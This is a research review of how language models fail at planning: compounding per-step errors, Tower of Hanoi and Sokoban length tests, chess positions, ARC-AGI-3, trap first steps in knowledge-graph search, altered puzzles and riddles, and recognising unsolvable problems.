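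Suppose a planner gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. A plan of *t* steps then succeeds with probability *pᵗ*. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the length at which the success rate falls to *s*:

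H = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which half the plans succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a planner's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, but it lets the planner manage plans ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3 32B, answering without a reasoning trace, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs, so the model must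 have become less accurate as it went on.

The model's own earlier mistakes were part of the reason. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the previous totals was wrong, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. Its accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate when a long history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

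Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered without writing anything down could do no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 99.99% per step. Adding numbers is more forgiving than planning, because the order doesn't matter and a mistake never makes the next step impossible. But these models were given the whole plan and still failed eventually, so a failure on a long problem is weak evidence that a model can't choose the right actions.

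### One box in a corridor

Longer planning problems usually also offer more choices. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed those choices to study length alone. Their Sokoban puzzles are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The shortest solution is to keep moving toward the goal until the box reaches it. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations, with eight attempts at each.

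Performance fell consistently when the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models solved almost none of the longest corridors. "Keep going" is right at every length, so no shortcut can have broken down here. The difficulty is counting the moves, since an answer with one too many or too few is wrong. Monti and colleagues suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each square compounds with length, as in the formula above. This fits the general decline but not GPT-5-mini's unexpected peak at around 50 squares, which they suspect comes from memorisation.

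In the longer corridors, the models often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, although a list of 100 moves takes up only a small part of that. They had got stuck repeating the same action or piece of reasoning, so a higher limit would probably only have produced more repetition. In some answers, the player also ended up on the goal square, where the box should have been. Monti and colleagues interpret this as a failure to respect the rules of the game, although counting one move too many would have the same result.

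In a further test with planning tools, GPT-5-mini received a correct PDDL domain for Sokoban and had to write only the PDDL problem, which describes the particular corridor. A conventional search program then found the plan. This should have removed any difficulty with planning, but accuracy improved only modestly. Just 7 of the 320 runs produced syntax errors. Far more often, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, so the search program solved the wrong puzzle. Vertical corridors, which spread the map over many lines of text, were especially hard.

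In the preprint, Monti and colleagues wrote that the results suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published version, they instead blame errors that accumulate and that the model can't recover from. The experiment with tools supports the later explanation and suggests more specifically that the model misreads the map. Twenty-five moves is not a general limit for language models, since Corrêa and colleagues found that newer ones could solve far more complicated competition tasks.

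### The Illusion of Thinking

A much more public dispute about length began in June 2025, when a group at Apple released a paper on reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that these models fail completely once puzzles reach a certain size. The group used Blocksworld and three other puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces change places.

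The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't help on the smallest puzzles and sometimes made results worse. It helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference.

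Some of the sudden collapse comes from measuring difficulty in disks. Suppose a model gets 99.73% of its moves right:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small and steady error rate looks like a cliff.

A steady error rate doesn't explain everything, because the first mistake in any long solution would then come after roughly the same number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, a model with the error rate in the table would complete the 11-move solution for three pairs 97% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed after about four moves.

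Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the experiment's design. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not 13. Some models had also stopped partway and written that the full list would be too long. More seriously, the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded.

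Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. The token limit does not explain the remaining failures. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit but suggests that the models stop early. With eight disks, however, the models typically failed by making a wrong move at around move 40, not by stopping. Random token sampling wasn't the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always output the most probable token. The program test shows that the models could reproduce a famous algorithm, but not that they could carry out its steps themselves.

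*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

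In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can take each of the others across and come back for the next. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings with no difficult decisions. With three seats, no routine can work for any number of pairs, because six pairs can't cross at all. The planner has to work out which crossings lead to a dead end.

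*The Illusion of Thinking* still shows that reasoning models of early and mid-2025 made mistakes in long procedures well before they reached their token limits, and that some failed on short puzzles with tight constraints. The stronger conclusion, that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier, does not follow. As Sinha and colleagues point out, the models began the Tower of Hanoi correctly, so they had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

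The shorter traces near the point of collapse also have more than one possible explanation. A resource-rational planner would give up early on a problem it expects to fail. But in Monti and colleagues' corridors, the models wrote more and more as the problems became harder.

### Plan length, object count and readable names

In most planning domains, the number of objects predicts the length of the shortest plan much less reliably than in the Tower of Hanoi, where the number of disks determines how many moves are needed. In an October 2026 study, Debnath and colleagues generated 200 problems in each of seven domains and looked for the shortest plan by trying all plans of one step, then two, and so on up to 12. In the three domains they kept for testing, the number of objects had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the length of the shortest plan. The correlation was 0.80 for the number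 of unmet goals and 0.93 for the standard heuristic function that ignores deleted facts. It was only 0.40 for a neural network built to predict plan length.

Counting goals worked almost perfectly for delivering packages (0.97) but less well in Blocksworld (0.76), where one goal can interfere with another, as in the Sussman anomaly.

Readable names also affect performance, independently of this structural difficulty. Debnath and colleagues renamed the terms in Blocksworld in stages and tested Qwen 2.5 72B on the same 40 problems each time, so longer plans can't explain the decline in its performance.

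| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The last two results differ by a single problem, so only the overall decline means much. Plan length didn't predict the model's success in every domain. In the package-delivery domain, the model solved almost no problems, even those with short plans. The study provides little evidence about long plans because the brute-force search failed on 37% of the Blocksworld problems, and the researchers had to leave those out.

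### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

A problem can be atypical without being longer or larger. Testing this requires some measure of how far a problem lies from the training data, which developers of commercial models keep secret. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used public records of games as a substitute. They assembled three sets of 500 positions:

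- **Well-known positions** had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- **Random-move positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but they still looked somewhat like ordinary openings.
- **Random-placement positions** had both kings and up to ten pieces per side on random squares, and would hardly ever arise in a real game.

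The models had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Illegal moves received the maximum loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model | Well-known | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
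| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

The best evidence that the models depended on familiar patterns is that they made far more illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions. Gemini 3 Flash chose an illegal move in 0.2% of well-known positions and 51.6% of random placements. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 2.2% to 72.0%, although its figures include answers that weren't in valid chess notation. The rules are the same in both kinds of position, so a player that had fully learned them should not make so many more illegal moves in the random ones.

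Move quality is harder to interpret because strange positions may also be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing itself and searches ahead, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 in its best set to 54 in its worst, roughly a 14-fold difference. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the difference was 16-fold. A large ratio therefore isn't enough to show that a model relies on memory.

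Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in well-known positions but by only 3.8% in random placements. In absolute terms, however, reasoning helped more in random placements, where it reduced the loss by about 32 hundredths of a pawn per 1,000 tokens, compared with 12 in well-known positions. GPT-5 had far more to gain in random placements, and reasoning removed nearly two thirds of its loss there, which is hard to explain as better recall. Its remaining loss was still about the value of a knight or bishop on every move, which would lose most games between strong players.

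In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) studied language models trained on chess, whose developers credited them with some understanding of the game. For comparison, Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. After training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, KinGPT found the right move in 81.7% of positions from new checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on games, commentary and chess websites, did so in 27.9%. A high puzzle score evidently doesn't require a broad understanding of chess.

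Another copy of KinGPT learned from 54,681 positions from games between chess programs. On the same puzzles, it found the right move only 2.2% of the time, and 28.3% of its answers were legal moves. This copy had less than 1% as many positions to learn from, and Tang's experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its type. The low scores therefore don't establish that the model failed to generalise from games to puzzles, even though finding the best move is the same task in both.

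Tang also let a general language model try up to ten times while a chess program rejected its bad moves. This raised the model's accuracy from 1.2% to 21.2%. But the program's feedback included a list of legal moves, and ten different random guesses from a list of 40 would include a single correct move 25% of the time. The improvement may therefore have little to do with knowledge of chess.

### Learning the rules of a new game

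ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a set of possible actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

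When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.51%. Pleiss and colleagues mention the low launch scores among the evidence for persistent limits on generalisation, but that evidence soon went out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

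Both setups run the same model, but the standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it could keep its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

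A large part of the failures on the standard setup therefore came from lost information. A model that works out a rule and then loses its reasoning may need extra actions to discover the rule again. The standard score still reflects what a user with that setup would get, but it underestimates what the model can work out. But more memory isn't always better. In the adding task, models that answered without reasoning did worse when they could see their own mistakes, and removing the history helped them.

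ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand to track the state. Zeng and colleagues built a system that makes models do this explicitly. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the network. Writing and testing the rules gives the model something close to the PDDL description that a search program starts from, so the model no longer has to rely on the game resembling one it has seen before.

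These models also saw the result of every action and could correct a mistake before it spoiled the rest of the plan. In the corridor and chess tests, models had to give a single answer without feedback. Feedback may therefore have contributed as much as newer models to the much better results on ARC-AGI-3.

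## When the task is built to mislead

A misleading problem is designed to cause a particular mistake, whereas a longer or less familiar one just gives a planner more chances to go wrong. An experimenter guesses which cue the planner follows and arranges the problem so that this cue points to the wrong choice. The Sussman anomaly does this to a planner that counts goals, and experimenters have tried to do the same with misleading names. Researchers have also searched for game positions that mislead game-playing programs in order to beat them.

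Average accuracy on ordinary problems poorly predicts how a planner will do on misleading ones. If the most attractive first move leads to success in 98% of problems, a planner that always takes it scores as well as one that works out the consequences of every move but errs 2% of the time. On a test of only the exceptions, the first planner scores 0%, while the second still scores about 98%.

### Attractive first steps that lead nowhere

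In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for traps in questions about knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a link from a film to its director and one from the director to a birthplace. To find where a film's director was born, a model starts at the film and follows these two links. Questions in two of the three sets they used typically take one to four such steps. The model always received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

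For each question, Wang and colleagues listed every possible first step and gave it two ratings. The first was a local score for how promising the step looked by itself. The second came from the graph and measured whether the answer could still be reached after that step and how long the remaining path was. A step counted as a trap if it had one of the highest local scores but left the model much worse off than some other step would have. Every question had at least one first step that led to the answer.

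Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing steps, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for most of the analysis. Single-step choice takes the step with the highest local score. Beam search keeps only the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. Simple look-ahead follows each option for two steps before choosing. FLARE, the team's own method, simulates many paths.

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after an error | Average step at which the first error came |
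|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |
| Simple look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |

The high figure for single-step choice partly follows from the definition of a trap, which must do well on the score that this method maximises. The figure for beam search is more surprising. Wang and colleagues think it took more traps because adding up local scores along each path strengthens their influence. Yet beam search also answered more questions correctly than single-step choice on all three question sets, so how often a method takes a trap is an imperfect guide to how well it does overall.

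Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step caused the later failures by forcing every method to begin with either a correct step or a trap. The methods all did about equally well after a correct step, and all failed after a trap. The researchers give no figures for this result, but conclude from it that early myopic choices are the main source of failure. That is plausible for these questions, though some traps cut off the answer completely, so no method could have recovered from them. Also, when a path has only a few steps, getting the first one right is a large part of the task, which would not be true of a plan with hundreds of steps.

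### Why a wider search doesn't help

Wang and colleagues also prove that local scores can mislead a planner by any amount. Here is a small example, in which each move earns points and the goal is the highest total after two moves.

| First move | Points now | Points for the next move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Greedy choice takes A and ends with 7 points instead of 21. Beam search with a width of three keeps A, B and C and discards D, so it also ends with 7. A width of four would keep D, but a fifth option worth 2 points now and nothing later would displace D. A planner that adds up the points from both moves before choosing takes D.

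The three propositions generalise this example:

- **Greedy choice.** Take any scoring rule that prefers one action to another in some state. For any horizon of at least two moves and any number *M*, there is a problem in which greedy choice earns nothing and the best plan earns at least *M*.
- **Beam search.** The same holds for a beam of any fixed width, because enough decoys will always crowd out the good first move.
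- **Look-ahead.** In some of these problems, looking one move past the current one is enough to find the best plan, while every policy that uses only local scores earns nothing.

Look-ahead has the same weakness further along. If the 20 points came one move later, a planner that adds up two moves would value D at 1 and choose A. Wang and colleagues show that when a planner counts only the next *k* moves out of *H*, there are problems in which it loses at least

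R_max × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single move and the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 moves and a look-ahead of two, the planner can miss four of the largest rewards. A complete search avoids this because D stays in its queue.

### FLARE

FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) uses a language model to propose up to eight moves at each step, then runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each whole path. The value of a move is the average score of the paths that pass through it. FLARE makes only the best first move, then plans again from the new position, which limits the damage from a bad estimate.

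Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with four language models and two existing knowledge-graph search programs. On average, FLARE answered 71.8% of questions correctly on the lowest-scoring set, compared with 59.8% for single-step choice. The gains on the other two sets were also between 11 and 12 percentage points. On the lowest-scoring set, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored about the same as GPT-4o with single-step choice in one program (58.1% and 58.2%) and higher in the other (73.9% and 68.6%).

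The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question in one set of tests, and about three times as many to reach the same accuracy without a limit on the number of proposed moves. Some of the gain may also come from better judging, because single-step choice never has a model evaluate a complete path. When FLARE failed, it was more often because it looped or stopped too early.

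### Does this describe reasoning?

Much of Wang and colleagues' conclusion that "reasoning is not planning" follows from how they define a reasoning-based policy. In their proofs and experiments, such a policy takes the action with the highest local score.

The proof about greedy choice fixes the scores first and then builds a problem to defeat them. This works against a planner whose rating of D doesn't depend on what comes after D. But a model could read the table above, write down the four totals and choose 21. Its rating of D would then change whenever the 20 changed, so nobody could fix the rating in advance and build a problem to defeat it. The propositions do not rule out a language model doing this in its reasoning trace.

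One of Wang and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that some models do something similar. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which some reasonable-looking actions make the goal impossible. A policy trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4% of the 200 tasks, and FLARE completed 77.8%, a difference of less than one task. ReAct, a common prompting method that alternates short reasoning steps with actions, completed 61.3%.

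The propositions apply to a model that writes out its look-ahead and then ignores it, as most models in the four-in-a-row tournament seemed to do. Researchers would have to run a similar experiment on another model to find out whether it also ignores its look-ahead.

### Familiar puzzles made easy

A problem can also mislead a model by resembling one whose answer the model has already learned. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

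One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon.

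Another unpuzzle raises a boat's weight limit from 100 kg to 300 kg. The passengers and supplies weigh 290 kg in total, so they can cross the river in one trip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit, but still gave a plan with five crossings.

In the unpuzzle based on the Linda problem, the description already includes Linda's activity in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 identified the classic problem, explained why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, and chose "bank teller". It used the rule that corrects the human error as a shortcut, applying it to a question where neither option is a conjunction.

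All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3, which did best on the unpuzzles, from 87.6% to 74.2%. In 22 of the 97 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

These failures could also mean that the models are bad at easy reasoning. To check, Malek and colleagues made a third version of 64 of the puzzles, which kept the logic of the unpuzzle but changed the setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with fans of three football clubs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models in this test.

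| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that resemblance to the original caused some of the failures, but the way Malek and colleagues selected the problems probably exaggerates the effect. Their instructions were to keep an unpuzzle only if large models still got it wrong, and to keep a version with a new setting only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Both rules widen the gap between settings, which for o3 is about three puzzles.

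Even in the new setting, o1 got only 59% right. Some of these versions may still have reminded it of the originals. For example, the puzzle about football fans who change sides in pairs is similar to the one about chameleons. Any errors this doesn't explain must have a cause other than memory.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues reported a similar test on newer models and on people. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

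Nine models answered every riddle ten times, without a thinking mode. One hundred people answered six riddles each.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong. But people often missed the trick in the genuine riddles.

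Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memory alone doesn't explain the scores, however, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but their scores on the altered riddles differed by more than 50 percentage points.

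The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. A few of the official answers are also debatable. One altered riddle mentions a railroad crossing and ends, "Can you spell that without any T's?" The official answer is no, because the word "that" contains a T, but this is as much a play on words as the original riddle.

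Guessing that there is a trick could be defended as ecologically rational, since nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has one, and so the form of the question was a valid cue in training. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are still not checking what the question requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support them by showing that a model can have learned the riddles and still detect when the trick has been removed.

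Reasoning before answering might also help. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) covers altered versions of classic probability problems. In one, the right answer was not to switch, but several models gave the classic answer, "switch". Models without active chain-of-thought reasoning did worst in this part of the study. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since o1 reasoned at length about the chameleon and Linda problems and still got them wrong.

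### The Einstellung effect

People can behave much like these models. In the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), a solution they have practised keeps them from noticing a simpler one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

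After several problems of this kind, participants received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure out 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most participants who had practised used the long method, while those who hadn't usually found the short one. Luchins also used jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25. The practised method gives 42 here. The answer is 28 − 3, but many of the practised participants could not find it.

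The unpuzzles resemble this last problem, because the familiar method gives a wrong answer and an easy one works. But Luchins could compare people who had practised with people who hadn't. A commercial language model's practice takes place in training, and outside researchers don't have a copy of the same model trained without the puzzle. The nearest substitute is to change the setting, as Malek and colleagues did.

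*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applied the idea to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models by putting worked examples in the prompt. The examples improved accuracy but did not change the number of steps in the models' solutions. The paper interprets their need for several steps as a sign of mental sets, but this isn't the human effect, in which practice makes people take unnecessary steps or miss the answer.

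### Why a shortcut can't prove that no plan exists

If a problem has no solution, every plan is wrong, and the only right answer is to say so. Take the Sussman anomaly on a table with room for only two stacks. The blocks can get into just four arrangements, shown here with each stack written from bottom to top:

```
A C B   ↔   A C | B   ↔   A | B C   ↔   B C A
```

The starting state is the second from the left. The goal tower, C B A, does not appear, so no plan exists. A complete search shows that there is no plan once it has examined all four states and its queue is empty.

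A planner that first puts every block on the table gets stuck because there is no room for C. But it gets stuck in the same way on the four-block problem with room for three stacks, which has an easy solution. Getting stuck shows only that the planner's method has failed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the problem is impossible. Malek and colleagues saw models make this mistake in travel planning, where they often tried a few routes at random and concluded that the task was impossible.

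Exhaustive search is practical only when there are few states, but a short proof can sometimes replace it. In the original chameleon puzzle, each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. This changes the remainders of all three counts, when divided by three, by the same amount. The counts 13, 15 and 17 start with different remainders (1, 0 and 2), so their remainders always stay different. But if the chameleons were all one colour, two of the counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal. The proof rules out every reachable state as a solution at once, which a rule for choosing the next action does not do.

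### Can models recognise impossible problems?

Early results on recognising unsolvable problems were poor. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in 2024. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) reports that all the models it tested had difficulty recognising when automatically generated workflow problems had no plan.

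*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which is a reasoning model. The ten unsolvable tasks were small modifications of solvable ones, such as a delivery problem with a city's only truck removed or a tower in which the blocks would have to form a circle. The models rarely said that any task was impossible. They did so in 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks and in one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks.

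Results had changed by October 2026, at least for everyday scheduling. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla, 256 of which have no solution. In one problem, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to the exam centre. The student can arrive by 8:35, so the problem has a solution if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30.

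| Model | Unsolvable problems called impossible | Solvable problems called impossible | Solvable problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 90.2% | 2.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning off | 64.1% | 41.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 89.5% | 4.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one unsolvable problem. It added up the costs incorrectly, so its plan went over the budget of 61,799 taka by one taka.

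The fine-tuned 2B model shows why the first column is not enough to judge a model. Masud and colleagues trained it on correct answers to 834 of the problems and tested it on the other 166. It learned to call nearly every problem impossible, perhaps because that answer is short and always the same. On the unsolvable problems alone, it would look better than the 27B model with reasoning.

Without reasoning, the 27B model may have been using a less extreme version of this shortcut. It solved 37.2% of the solvable problems in the easy set but only 7.4% in the hard set, while the share of unsolvable problems it correctly labelled rose from 54.0% to 67.0%. A model that outputs "impossible" whenever it can't find a plan would produce this pattern.

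Many of these problems are also easier to prove impossible than an unsolvable Blocksworld problem. One addition is enough to show that the student's case is impossible, but a planner moving blocks may have to rule out every arrangement it could reach. The reachability questions in ACPBench Hard are closer to the Blocksworld task, and Qwen3.5 27B answered only a little over half of them correctly, even with reasoning.

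## Learned shortcuts inside a search algorithm

A planner that always starts by putting every block on the table gets stuck when the table has no room. The same rule does much less harm as a heuristic function, because a search algorithm can recover when the rule favours the wrong move.

### A bad estimate in a complete search

Take the four-block problem again. C is on A, B and D are on the table, the table has room for three stacks, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. To turn "everything on the table first" into a heuristic function, count the blocks that are not on the table. The starting state scores 1, because only C is off the table. Greedy best-first search then goes as follows:

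1. It takes the starting state from its queue and uses the rules of Blocksworld to generate every state one legal move away. Moving C onto B or D leaves the score at 1, and the other four moves raise it to 2. No move lowers the score, so a planner that only accepts improvements would stop here.
2. It takes one of the two states that score 1, say the one with C on B, and adds that state's new successors to the queue. They all score 2.
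3. It takes the other state that scores 1, with C on D. One of its successors has B on C, which is on D.
4. Every state in the queue now scores 2, so the search may examine several useless ones. Unless it finds another plan first, it eventually takes the state with B on C. Moving A onto B then meets the goal.

The misleading score wastes some time, but the four blocks can be arranged on the table in only 72 ways, so the search can examine at most 72 states.

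The search generates states with exact rules and recognises the goal with an exact test, so any plan it returns is correct. A bad estimate only delays a state, unless the heuristic function returns infinity, which marks the state as a dead end and causes the search to discard it. If the state is not a dead end, discarding it could remove the only route to the goal. Chen and colleagues, who tested heuristic functions as well as the action-picking programs described earlier, replaced infinite estimates with a large number, which sends the state to the back of the queue but keeps it available.

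### Heuristic functions written by language models

A language model can write the estimate as a program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a model write 25 heuristic functions in Python for each planning domain. They tried each one in a greedy best-first search on training tasks and kept the best. The language model was not used on the test tasks, which came from eight competition domains and could need hundreds of steps.

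| Method | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|
| Search with heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |
| Search with a standard heuristic, in C++ | 295 |
| Search with a standard heuristic, in Python | 243 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, writing the plans itself | 202 |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing the plans itself | 174 |
| DeepSeek-V3, writing the plans itself | 48 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved more than twice as many tasks by writing heuristics for a search algorithm as by writing plans directly. The gap may be smaller for newer models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro can compete with search programs when it writes plans directly. Those plans still need to be checked.

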